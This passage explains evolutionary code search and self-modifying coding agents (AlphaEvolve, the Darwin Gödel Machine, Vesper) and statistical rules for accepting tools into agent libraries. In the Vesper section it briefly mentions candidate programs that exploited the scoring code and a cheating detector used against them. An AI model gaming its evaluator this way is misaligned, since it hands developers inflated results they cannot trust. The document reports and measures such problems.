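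Suppose one loader always skips five rows and scores 0.7, because most of the test workbooks have their header on row six. A second loader looks for the row that most resembles a list of column names. This approach is better, but the loader scores only 0.5 because it crashes on blank rows. Fixing that bug would raise its score to 0.9, while the first loader has little room to improve. Greedy choice would discard the second loader before anyone could fix it. Under the weighted rule above, with a third program scoring 0.6, the second loader has a 9% chance of being chosen at each draw. If the archive stayed the same, it would have about an 85% chance of being chosen at least once in 20 draws.

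Most weak programs are not stepping stones to better ones. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, each with 100 iterations, the final best program was typically only six steps from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on competitive programming tasks. Most of the iterations went to branches that contributed nothing to the final program. Some of that waste comes from keeping options open, but the short lineages also suggest that long chains of stepping stones were uncommon on these tasks.

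### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, a DeepMind system that evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines, using millions of model outputs. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines with thousands of outputs. The user supplies a starting program and code that scores it. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, the documentation for the commercial service, says the starting program should already work correctly.

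AlphaEvolve uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many candidates and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to add occasional suggestions of higher quality. Its archive of programs combines ideas from islands and MAP-Elites. Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results on the most important one, perhaps because programs that excel in different ways give the models more varied examples.

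For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for the answer instead of evolving the answer directly. Each candidate program has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best answer found so far. Programs that succeed early tend to make large improvements, while later ones tend to make fine adjustments. The final answer may therefore come from several quite different programs run in sequence.

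AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best for this setting was 49, from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. The changes behind AlphaEvolve's matrix results took 15 successive mutations. On a set of over 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

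Google also put some of the evolved code into use. A new scheduling rule recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. Another program makes an operation used to train Gemini 23% faster on average, which cuts total training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues tested both programs on data that the search had not used, so these gains are unlikely to come from fitting the cases used in the search.

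The researchers ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time to see which parts mattered. They used two tasks, matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In the version without evolution, the model received the same starting program every time, and it did worse than the full system on both tasks with the same amount of computation. Removing background information from the prompts also hurt performance on both. Using only a small model or evolving only one function hurt performance on matrix multiplication.

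AlphaEvolve's ablation is good evidence that later attempts benefit from seeing earlier ones. However, the version without evolution couldn't build on its successes at all, and the ablation doesn't compare AlphaEvolve with a much simpler method that passes along working programs without islands or a grid.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applied the same idea to a coding agent that modifies itself. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change on programming tasks instead.

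The search starts from an agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each iteration, the chosen parent reads the logs of its test runs, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. The underlying language model stays the same. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

An agent is more likely to become a parent if it has a high score and few children. In a simplified version of this rule, an agent's weight is its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.1, while one that scores 0.3 and has none gets 0.3, so the second is three times as likely to be the next parent. This keeps the search from returning endlessly to a strong agent it has already explored.

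After 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On the full set of Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent scored higher, 38.0%, on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, while the starting agent scored about the same on those tasks as on the full set. This kind of gap is common when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores. The SWE-bench score may also be somewhat high, because it comes from tasks used in selection.

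Many of the changes improved the agent's tools. The original editing tool could only show or replace a whole file, while an evolved version could show selected lines and replace a particular passage. Other changes made the agent try a task several times and use a model to choose the best attempt. These improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks and the starting agent 19.0%. With o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, they solved 33.0% and 23.0%.

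Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A greedy search would have rejected both. A weaker agent can therefore lead to a better one, though a greedy search might have reached the same result another way.

Zhang and colleagues ran two ablations. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so agents that became better at coding could not use that skill to make later changes. That version improved early and then levelled off. The other had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so a bad change made later progress harder. Both finished with lower scores than the full system on both benchmarks. But always modifying the latest agent is a fairly weak alternative. A tougher comparison would always modify the best agent so far, or make 80 separate modifications of the starting agent and choose the best. Further comparisons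 would be slow and expensive, because a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and a large budget for model use.

The DGM keeps its archive and its rule for choosing parents fixed, but more recent systems change different parts of this design. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Hyperagents (2026) lets the system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This addresses the problem that an agent with a low score may still have strong descendants.

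Unlike self-modifying systems, the system in *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) keeps the basic agent fixed and evolves only the written guidance and skills that direct it. The paper also describes Escher-Loop, which evolves solvers together with the guidance used to produce them, and a line of work that trains the model during the search.

### More work on each candidate

Vesper uses a coding agent to vary programs, and the agent can test and repair its code before submitting it. Vesper has islands but no MAP-Elites grid. Ishibashi and colleagues compared it with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve in which the model writes each change in a single reply.

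The task was to pack 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best human result was 2.634, and AlphaEvolve had reached 2.6358. Each run had 40 million tokens. The table shows the best of two runs for each setting, after the researchers excluded programs that exploited the scoring code. The Vesper versions shown had neither its cheating detector nor access to a database of past attempts.

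| System and model | Candidates | Tokens per candidate | Cost | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vesper, GPT-5.2-Codex | 452 | 89,600 | $391 | 2.63599 |
| Vesper, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 110 | 369,600 | $42 | 2.63586 |
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.2-Codex | 1,510 | 26,500 | $245 | 2.54142 |
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 1,487 | 26,900 | $27 | 2.48092 |

Vesper did better than OpenEvolve with far fewer candidates. Even with the cheaper model, it beat OpenEvolve with the more expensive one, at about a sixth of the cost. Ishibashi and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve on a $392 budget, which produced 4,239 candidates, but it reached only 2.502. That run used GPT-5.2, which had done worse in OpenEvolve than GPT-5.2-Codex, so the comparison is less fair than the spending suggests.

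The researchers conclude that a fixed budget gives better results when spent on fewer, better candidates. This seems plausible, but the candidate count is a little misleading. A Vesper agent may test and discard several versions before submitting one, so each candidate is already the product of a small search. The result supports letting the model repair its work immediately, but it comes from only one task.

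Vesper's agents could also query a database of all previous attempts. This gave no clear benefit in two runs per setting, although it could have helped the agents avoid repeating mistakes. Reading the history takes tokens that could otherwise be used to generate new candidates.

### Comparisons with simpler search

Cheng and colleagues ran OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve on ten problems in computer systems, using two models and three runs for each combination. No system was consistently best, which suggests that the details of an evolutionary system may not matter greatly. Counting ties, OpenEvolve was best in nine of the 20 pairings of problem and model, ShinkaEvolve in eight and GEPA in six. GEPA did better with GPT-5, and ShinkaEvolve with Gemini 3 Pro.

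Each system had 100 iterations, but the work per iteration differs between systems. OpenEvolve makes one language model call per iteration. ShinkaEvolve makes 12 extra calls every ten iterations to draw general lessons, for an average of 2.2 calls per iteration. GEPA makes about one call per iteration but runs 6 to 11 evaluations. The ranking might therefore be different if the researchers had given each system the same budget instead of the same number of iterations.

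Gideoni and colleagues compared evolutionary systems with two much simpler methods under the same budget. In independent sampling, a model writes many programs from the same prompt, and the researchers keep the best. In sequential sampling, the model writes a batch, then sees a random selection of the programs that ran successfully and writes another batch. The researchers use the scores only at the end, to pick the best program.

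| Tasks and budget | Evolutionary system | Independent sampling as good or better | Sequential sampling as good or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems, $20 each | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 10 optimisation contest problems, 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions, 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Sequential sampling was competitive in all three areas. It is a basic form of evolution, since later programs build on earlier ones, but it has no islands, archive of elites or score-weighted choice of parents. These additions must therefore bring little benefit in this setting, or too little to justify using them. Independent sampling did poorly in the machine-learning competitions, where a first attempt usually needs correction and feedback is more useful.

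The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem, so luck may have affected individual results. On the contest problems, they used public test scores, which are an imperfect guide. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from similar contests on hidden tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. There is no obvious reason to suspect bias against ShinkaEvolve, though. Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, where ShinkaEvolve's lead developer works, and the team tuned some of ShinkaEvolve's settings to help it.

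How people formulate a problem can matter more than the search. For one mathematical inequality, where a lower bound is better, AlphaEvolve and the three methods that Gideoni and colleagues ran all improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem to allow a wider class of functions, and their three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly twenty times as large. They point to a similar pattern in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a study of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, where a better formulation or a hint about a theorem could determine whether the system made progress.

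Hints in the prompt can also make a search method look better than it is. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in all three runs when the prompt included expert advice on packing circles, but in only one of three runs with a minimal prompt. A comparison in which only one system receives such advice is weak evidence about the search methods.

Another problem is that when scores are noisy, a search can select programs that scored well by luck. Gideoni and colleagues had three methods design agents for competition mathematics: ShinkaEvolve, another evolutionary system called ADAS, and independent sampling. On new questions, all the selected agents did worse than asking the same model several times and taking the most common answer. There were so few test questions that each method had mostly selected agents that got lucky. Repeated testing showed that ShinkaEvolve's agent had a 49% chance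 of beating the one from independent sampling in a single run.

These results also raise doubts about OpenEvolve as a baseline for Vesper. On the same circle-packing task, independent sampling with Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 2.632 for $20, while OpenEvolve with GPT-5.2-Codex reached 2.541 for $245. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ, but it suggests OpenEvolve performed unusually badly in that study. Circle packing may also be too easy a task to reveal differences between good search methods. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that another evolutionary system beat AlphaEvolve's published result on a circle-packing problem with three models, and with a small open model given extra time.

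### When evolution is worth the cost

Evolution helps most when a good program needs several improvements and each one raises the evaluator's score for the program. Suppose a program needs three independent improvements, and a model finds any particular one in 10% of attempts. The chance of getting all three in one attempt is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so independent sampling would need 1,000 attempts on average. A search that keeps each improvement as it appears would need about ten attempts for each, or 30 in total.

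With a stronger model, step-by-step search can lose its advantage. If the model finds each improvement 80% of the time, about half of its attempts contain all three, so it needs about two independent samples on average. Adding the improvements one at a time would take nearly four. Step-by-step search also doesn't help if the score rises only when all three improvements are present, because a promising partial solution then scores the same as a useless one.

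This fits the evidence reasonably well. AlphaEvolve's matrix program needed many successive changes, and its evaluator could detect gradual progress. On circle packing, a good model can write a nearly optimal program in one attempt. The results on the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions are harder to interpret. AlphaEvolve reached 593, while the best simple method in the $20 comparison reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. This gap shows that methods can tie at $20 while all remaining far from the best known answer. It doesn't show that AlphaEvolve's search method was better, because AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

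Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at much larger budgets. They cite later work on mathematical proofs in which a very simple evolutionary system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. This result supports simple evolution over complex evolution, but it is weaker evidence that independent sampling would match evolution on problems that need a long series of improvements.

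For the spreadsheet loader, a few independent attempts and some repair would probably be enough. At 20,000 tokens per candidate, a search through 100 candidates would use 2 million tokens. If the resulting loader saved 1,200 tokens per sheet, it would have to load about 1,700 sheets to recover those tokens, compared with 17 for a loader written in one attempt. A longer search makes more sense for code such as Google's training code, where a 1% saving applies to a very large amount of computation.

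## How the loop decides which tools to keep

Google could measure how much computing time its evolved training code saved. A spreadsheet loader is harder to score, because its value depends on whether the worker will do better on future tasks with the tool in its library. Nobody can observe that when the tool is new, so every selection criterion uses a proxy that is easier to measure.

| Criterion | What the system needs | A bad loader that still passes |
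|---|---|---|
| The code runs | Somewhere safe to run it | One that takes a title line for the header |
| It passes tests that a model wrote | A model that knows the right output | One whose test repeats the mistake in the code |
| It raises the score on labelled tasks | Tasks with known answers | One that fixes six workbooks and breaks five |
| A model judges it sound | A capable reviewer | One that returns a tidy table without its last row |
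| The worker does at least as well when it repeats a task with the tool | Tasks to repeat, and the budget to repeat them | One that the worker calls once before parsing the sheet by hand |

The table lists the criteria roughly from least to most demanding. The order isn't a strict ranking, since known answers, where they exist, are better evidence than a model's opinion.

### What each criterion lets through

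Yunjue Agent relies mainly on whether the code runs, which Li and colleagues call a "robust binary signal". It also revises tools after errors, but it doesn't compare results with and without a tool. Code that runs isn't necessarily correct, and the tool-writing benchmark by Xia and colleagues scores execution and correctness separately.

Tests that a model writes for its own code can catch a wrong column name or a missing row. But if the model assumes headers are always on row six, it will also put them on row six in its test workbook, so the test won't catch that mistake.

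Labelled tasks avoid this problem because the answers come from elsewhere, but they take a lot of work to make. Yang and colleagues note that in a data lake an expert has to find, clean and join the right files to answer a single question. An average score can also rise while an agent starts failing tasks it used to solve. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied agents that edit their own skill file and keep any edit that raises the average on a validation set, a set of tasks reserved for such decisions. Depending on the model and benchmark, the accepted edits made the agent fail 2.5% to 42.8% of the items it could already solve. The same can happen with tools. If a revised loader reads six new workbooks but fails on five old ones, the score rises by one, but the worker is worse off if workbooks like the old five are more common.

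A model can review new tools without labeled data. *ToolSmith* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes tools for agents that answer questions about images using web search. The system runs each new tool once on a dummy input, with a ten-second limit. A model then reads the code and scores it from 0 to 5 on each of four criteria, including how it handles edge cases and how well it fits the task. To be accepted, the tool needs an average of at least 3 and no score below 1. The system doesn't have the agent retry any questions with the tool before accepting it.

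The researchers varied which model wrote the tools and which model used them. The table shows percent accuracy on FVQA, a set of questions that combine an image with outside facts.

| Model that wrote the added tools | Used by Qwen3-VL-8B | Used by Qwen3-VL-32B | Used by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added tools | 55.0 | 62.7 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.0 | 60.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.0 | 63.2 | 55.2 |
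| GPT-5 | 58.0 | 64.6 | 56.1 |

Tools written by the weakest tool-writing model passed both checks, yet every worker did worse with them than with no added tools. The same happened on a second benchmark. Sun and colleagues read the weak model's code and found logic bugs that the review had missed. GPT-5's tools helped on average, but a few returned wrong information, and a worker sometimes used a tool's output instead of a correct result it already had. The differences are all in the same direction, but they are small and the researchers treat them as illustrative.

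Developers can measure how often a judge is wrong. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), a model judge passed 10% of the runs that a more reliable reference check failed, and it rejected 21% of those the reference passed. For a simpler check, which compared the agent's actions with reference actions, the corresponding rates were 21% and 12%. With only 20 tasks, the differences between the two could be due to chance. A false rejection loses a good tool, while a false acceptance puts a bad one in the library. To show with 95% confidence that a judge wrongly accepts at most 5% of bad runs, a developer needs to test it on 59 bad runs with no wrong acceptances, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

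### How TEAL tests a tool

TEAL, the system for data lakes, relies on reruns. Five agents build and check the library for the worker, going through the training questions in batches of five:

1. The worker answers the batch with the current library. TEAL records which tools it used, which it ignored, and where it took many steps in a row without any tool.
2. The Explorer inspects the data lake without seeing any questions or trajectories. It proposes tools that a domain expert might prepare in advance, such as a search tool with a prebuilt catalogue of column names and sample rows. It runs on the first batch and on every fourth batch after that.
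3. The Critic reads the trajectories. It can propose a new tool, a repair to an existing one, or clearer guidance for a useful tool that the worker ignored.
4. The Toolsmith writes the code for the proposals from the Explorer and the Critic and runs unit tests on it.
5. The Skill Writer updates the skill file to match.
6. The worker answers the questions that prompted each change again, and TEAL compares the new trajectories with the old ones. If an answer has changed, the Analyst compares the evidence for the two answers.

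A rerun must pass three checks, the first of which is that the worker called the new or changed tool. If it didn't, the Skill Writer revises the instructions and the worker tries again, because the problem is more often in the instructions than in the code.

Second, the worker must still finish the task without many extra steps. If the original run took n steps, the rerun may take up to

n + max(2, 0.2n)

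steps. A task that took 8 steps may now take 10, and one that took 20 may take 24. The rerun also fails if it produces no answer where the original run produced one.

The third check applies only when the answer changes. The Analyst compares the evidence for the old and new answers, such as whether the final value appears in a tool's output or the worker merely asserted it. The rerun fails only if the evidence favours the old answer, so it passes when the evidence is inconclusive.

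TEAL keeps the change if at least one rerun passes all three checks. Otherwise it allows one round of repair and then reverts the change.

None of these checks requires an improvement. A rerun can pass with the same answer and two extra steps, and one passing rerun is enough even if the others fail. The rule filters out tools that the worker ignores and tools that clearly slow it down or mislead it, but it may keep a tool whose output is wrong but plausible. For example, if the loader drops the last row of a sheet and the worker reports the resulting total, the Analyst could treat the total as supported because it appears in a tool's output.

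### What TEAL's library achieved

Yang and colleagues tested each finished library on questions they had not used to build it. KramaBench had 53 test questions over a data lake of 1,742 files, and LakeQA had 80 over 4,180 tables. The table shows accuracy averaged over three runs, with Sonnet 5 as the worker and a limit of 15 steps per question.

| Library | KramaBench | LakeQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 35.8% |
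| Every tool that ran (Yunjue Agent's method) | 66.8% | 25.8% |
| TEAL | 72.5% | 57.5% |

On LakeQA, keeping every tool that ran was worse than having no tools. One of these tools searched the data lake line by line for a piece of text. The system kept it because it had worked once, on a simple search, while the system was building the library. During the test, 121 of its 126 calls timed out. Each failed call used one of the worker's 15 steps, so the worker often ran out of steps before it had an answer.

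The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection criterion. Yang and colleagues ran the released code for Yunjue Agent's method with their own worker, but TEAL also has an Explorer and written guidance and gets its proposals differently. None of the published ablations removes the reruns alone. TEAL's rule might have accepted the slow search tool, since a single passing rerun on a simple search would have been enough. The example does show that one successful execution is poor evidence of how a tool will perform on harder questions.

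TEAL's gain on KramaBench is about five of the 53 questions, so the choice of test questions could account for some of it. But all four workers improved on both benchmarks at this step limit, which strengthens the case for a real benefit. They gained 5.1 to 9.3 points on KramaBench and 4.6 to 26.7 points on LakeQA.

Removing the Explorer lowered TEAL's KramaBench score only from 72.5% to 71.6%, which is within the variation between runs. Removing the written guidance lowered the score more.

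The researchers also built libraries with information that TEAL normally lacks. With the correct answers to the training questions, the score was 72.7%, almost the same as without them. Yang and colleagues conclude that the reruns already provide the feedback that answers would give. They may be right, but an experiment with 53 test questions could miss a difference of a few points. The answers may also have added little because they can show that the worker failed without showing which tool would have helped. Full worked solutions raised the score to 75.6%. With these, TEAL built a tool that joined tables on both state and metropolitan area and could match names with different punctuation, whereas the tool it had built without them only standardised state names.

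Counting steps also misses part of a tool's cost. TEAL's tools and guidance made the fixed part of the prompt two to three times as long, and the worker reads that part at every step. Most workers also wrote more per step, perhaps because they had more tools to choose from. But the tools return compact results, which cut the new text that three of the four workers read on KramaBench by 37% to 63%. Reusing the stored prompt keeps the overhead down, but the savings were smaller with the more expensive Opus 4.8.

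### Why a tight step limit gives better feedback

With Sonnet 5 and a limit of 10 steps, TEAL's gains grew to 22.6 points on KramaBench and 30.4 on LakeQA, as expected, since a tool that replaces several steps helps most when steps are scarce. The step limit used while building the library also affects how good the library is later.

Yang and colleagues built one LakeQA library with a limit of 20 steps and another with a limit of 30, then tested both with 30 steps. The worker scored 68.3% with the 20-step library, 64.2% with the 30-step library, and 59.6% without a library. In other tests with limits of 20 to 30 steps, a library built at the same limit as the test sometimes did worse than no library. Libraries built at a lower limit than the test's always did better than no library.

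When the worker fails under a tight step limit, it leaves a script unfinished or gives no answer, and the Critic can identify what used up the steps. A tool that saves one step may turn that failure into a success, so a rerun can distinguish useful tools from useless ones. With 30 steps, the worker solves most questions without a new tool, and adding one rarely changes the result. Because TEAL requires only that the rerun is no worse, many useless tools could pass at that limit.

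The two LakeQA libraries differ by only about three questions out of 80, so the broader pattern across four workers and two benchmarks is better evidence. Yang and colleagues don't explain why their headline results at 30 steps use a library built under the 15-step limit for one benchmark and the 20-step limit for the other. If they chose the limits after seeing the test scores, the advantage is somewhat inflated. A tight limit also favours tools that save steps, and it may do little to expose a fast tool that returns wrong answers.

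### Practice questions without known answers

TEAL needs questions but not their answers, so a model can make up the questions. Yang and colleagues built a question generator called TEAL-Q for data lakes with few or no users yet. It starts from a small set of example questions that show the style and difficulty. For each new question, a model examines a group of related files, drafts a question and computes its answer from the data. It then makes the question harder in up to three rounds, for instance by adding a second table or a file that is difficult to parse. To check that the question can be answered from the data, it turns the solution into a program and confirms that the program gives the same answer. Finally, it rewrites the question in ordinary language and leaves out details that the worker should find for itself.

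TEAL receives only the finished question. The computed answer could be wrong without much harm, because it only serves to keep the question answerable. With libraries built from 50 such questions per data lake, Sonnet 5 scored 72.2% on KramaBench and 56.3% on LakeQA, close to the 72.5% and 57.5% it scored with libraries built from real questions. The other three workers showed a similar pattern. A company could therefore build a library before anyone has used its data lake. The generator still needs the example questions, though, and poor examples might lead to tools for the wrong kind of work.

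### How useless tools pass by chance

A language model rarely takes exactly the same steps twice. A rerun can go well because the worker happened to open the right file first, and the new tool then gets credit for it. The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements of TEAL. Suppose a useless tool passes any one rerun with probability 0.2 and the reruns are independent. The chance that it passes at least one of k reruns is

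1 − (1 − 0.2)^k

For five reruns this is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Requiring two passes lowers it to 26%.

| Passes required in five reruns | Useless tool (0.2 per rerun) | Generally useful tool (0.8 per rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| At least two | 26% | 99% |
| At least three | 6% | 94% |

Requiring a second pass barely lowers a generally useful tool's chance of acceptance. If each of ten batches produced one useless proposal, about seven would enter the library under the one-pass rule and fewer than three under the two-pass rule. Repair makes the problem worse, because if the repaired tool is still useless and gets five more reruns, its total chance of acceptance under the one-pass rule rises to 89%.

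Requiring a tool to pass on several questions excludes specialised tools. A loader for workbooks with displaced headers may be relevant to only one question in a batch of five, so it can never pass twice. Repeating that one question is a better test. Suppose a tool must pass two out of two reruns on the same question. A useless tool then has a 4% chance of getting in on each question and an 18% chance over five questions, compared with 67% before. The specialised loader, if it passes 80% of reruns on its one question, gets in 64% of the time. This rule doubles the number of reruns and rejects some good tools.

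Real reruns aren't fully independent, because they share the same tool and the same worker. A tool that fails on large files will fail every time a task with a large file is rerun, which is a reason to include varied tasks as well as repeated ones.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Choosing the best of many candidates creates a related problem. Take 20 equally good loaders, each of which would succeed on 50% of all possible tasks, and score each one on 20 tasks. Some will get lucky. The expected score of the apparent winner is approximately

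p + κ × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true success rate, n is the number of tasks, and κ depends on the number of candidates (about 1.87 for 20). The square root comes to 0.112 here, so the winner will show a success rate of about 71%. On new tasks it will return to 50%. Testing each loader on 80 tasks would lower the winner's expected score to about 60%, and 320 tasks would lower it to 55%. These figures are also illustrations, and they assume that the candidates' scores vary independently.

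Hu and Tang (2026) measured this inflation in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had small language models rewrite their own instructions over many generations, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored higher on a fixed set of tasks. With 16 tasks, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 tasks not used for selection. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The exact numbers are for instructions and may not apply to tools, but the statistical effect doesn't depend on what is being selected.

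The problem is worse when little real improvement is left to find. Hu and Tang tested GEPA, the evolutionary system that writes diagnoses of failures, with 16 validation tasks. When they started it from a simple program on a question-sorting task, the validation score rose by 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. When they started it from its own best program on two tasks, the validation score rose by 25 points on each, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

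Larger selection sets made the reported scores more accurate but didn't always produce better results. In Hu and Tang's experiments, larger sets helped on the question-sorting task but not on school mathematics. GEPA's real gains did not grow with the size of its validation set, perhaps because larger sets left less of the budget for new candidates.

### What stricter rules cost

A system can demand stronger evidence before it accepts a change. The SAGE rule compares the old and new versions on the same items and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. If the versions are equally good, each remaining item is equally likely to favor either one. The new version would then win at least five of eight such items 36% of the time, so five wins and three losses are weak evidence that it is better. It would win all eight only 0.4% of the time. The rule also limits how many previously solved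 items a change may break.

Wang and colleagues found that this rule gave a better final score than the usual rule in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. With DeepSeek-V4 on a set of mathematics problems, accepted edits broke 36.5% of the solved problems under the usual rule and none under this one, and the final score rose from 34.2% to 48.8%.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a similar test that can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. The evidence score starts at 1. Each win multiplies it by 1.5, each loss multiplies it by 0.5, and the system accepts the change when the score reaches 20. Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. A useless candidate has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, no matter when the test stops, so up to five out of 100 useless candidates could still get in on average. When small models edited their own prompts and no real gain was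 available, the PACE test accepted almost no changes. Keeping every change that scored higher led to 13 to 21 accepted changes per run, and 72% to 100% of those did not help on fresh tasks.

Hu and Tang, however, found that none of the stricter rules they tested reliably beat simply keeping the higher score, in a study whose design they fixed in advance. Two of the rules finished 1.6 and 2.1 points lower on average, differences that could be due to chance. A conventional paired test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points on the question-sorting task with two models, probably because a real improvement rarely wins on enough tasks in a small set to pass. Hu and Tang also suggest that keeping the higher score may be partly self-limiting, because when a version wins by luck, later candidates have to beat its inflated score, which blocks some bad changes along with some good ones.

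These findings are compatible if strict rules help most when bad changes are frequent and do lasting damage, and do the most harm when a few real improvements must be detected on a small validation set. Consistent with this, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) reports that, under its acceptance rule, the gain lost by wrongly rejecting good changes shrinks exponentially as the validation set grows. However, all three experimental studies concern text that guides a model. A tool with fixed code gives more consistent output, so fewer tasks may be needed to detect the same difference.

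### Held-out tasks and repeated runs

Under any selection rule, only tasks never used for selection can give an unbiased estimate of the gain. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and current versions on 64 such tasks removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This scoring took about a tenth of the resources used by the search. Sixty-four tasks are enough to expose a large false gain, but confirming a real gain of three points would take a few hundred. If the developers then use these tasks to choose between versions, the tasks can no longer provide an unbiased estimate.

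Running each task several times reduces the error from randomness in the worker's results, but not the error from the choice of tasks. If the worker has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks, the standard error of its score is about 11 points with one run per task and 6.5 points with three. But if it always solves ten of the tasks and always fails the other ten, repeating them adds no information, and only testing it on new tasks can show how typical those 20 were.

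The method in *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tests each change on tasks it should help with, tasks chosen to prove it wrong, and tasks where it might hurt performance. The system can't use the final test tasks when it proposes changes.

For the spreadsheet loader, the model could use one group of workbooks while writing the code and a second group to decide whether to keep it. Developers would reserve a third group for measuring the gain. Testing 20 workbooks three times with the loader and three times without it would use about 108,000 tokens, at the earlier rates of 300 and 1,500 tokens per sheet. Writing the loader took 20,000 tokens, so adding the test raises the break-even point from 17 sheets to 107. The test is worth running for a loader that a team will use every day, but probably not for one that it will need a few dozen times.

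## Keeping a growing tool library usable

Once the spreadsheet loader has passed its tests, the worker may read its description on every question, including the nine in ten that don't need it. This hardly matters with three tools in the library, but with two hundred, the descriptions can take up more of the prompt than the task does, several tools may do nearly the same job, and later edits may have broken a few. The system therefore has to index its tools, narrow the choice for each task, merge duplicates, track revisions and delete tools that no longer help.

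Most of the measurements come from libraries of written skills rather than callable tools. The reasoning about when to delete an entry applies fairly well to tools too, because it depends on whether the worker does better with the entry than without it. Findings about how entries degrade apply less well, because code is easier to test than written instructions.

### What each extra tool costs

If a library has 200 tools with 100-token descriptions, a worker that sees all of them reads 20,000 tokens of descriptions at every step. Over a ten-step task, that adds up to 200,000 tokens, before any savings from reusing the stored prompt.

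Each added tool also gives the worker another chance to choose wrongly. Suppose every irrelevant tool has a 0.1% chance of being chosen over the right one, independently of the others. With ten tools, the worker picks correctly 0.999⁹ of the time, or about 99%. With 200 tools, this falls to 0.999¹⁹⁹, or 82%. In practice, some tools cause more trouble than others. A near-duplicate of the right tool probably causes more confusion than fifty unrelated ones, and a single bad tool can do a lot of damage, like the slow search tool that used up the worker's steps in the TEAL experiments.

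### Narrowing the choice for each task

A system can mostly avoid this problem by showing the worker only a few tools, as Voyager does with its five closest matches. Newer systems also base the choice on how well each tool has worked.

*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes TrackRL, which builds a library of short written skills while it trains a small model by reinforcement learning. The training adjusts the model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Each skill includes a sentence on when it applies. TrackRL converts that sentence and the current task into numerical summaries, measures how similar they are, and excludes any skill that scores below 0.70. It ranks up to ten of the remaining skills and selects the top three. If no skill reaches 0.70, it selects none, which is better than giving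 the model irrelevant advice.

The ranking uses this score:

score = 0.1 × r + 0.9 × (u + 0.2 × √(ln(1 + N) / (1 + n)))

Here r is the similarity, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and u is the skill's estimated usefulness, the change in success rate when the model sees it. TrackRL has selected this skill n times and made N selections in total. The square root term gives a bonus to skills that have rarely been selected. The following values are made up and assume N is 10,000.

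| Skill | r | u | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close match with no measured benefit | 0.95 | 0 | 400 | 0.12 |
| Looser match that raises success by 10 points | 0.875 | 0.10 | 400 | 0.20 |
| Looser match that is new | 0.875 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |

The new skill ranks first because nobody yet knows whether it works. If its estimated usefulness stays at zero, it drops below the proven skill after about 21 selections. Similarity mainly affects whether a skill is considered and has little effect on how it then ranks.

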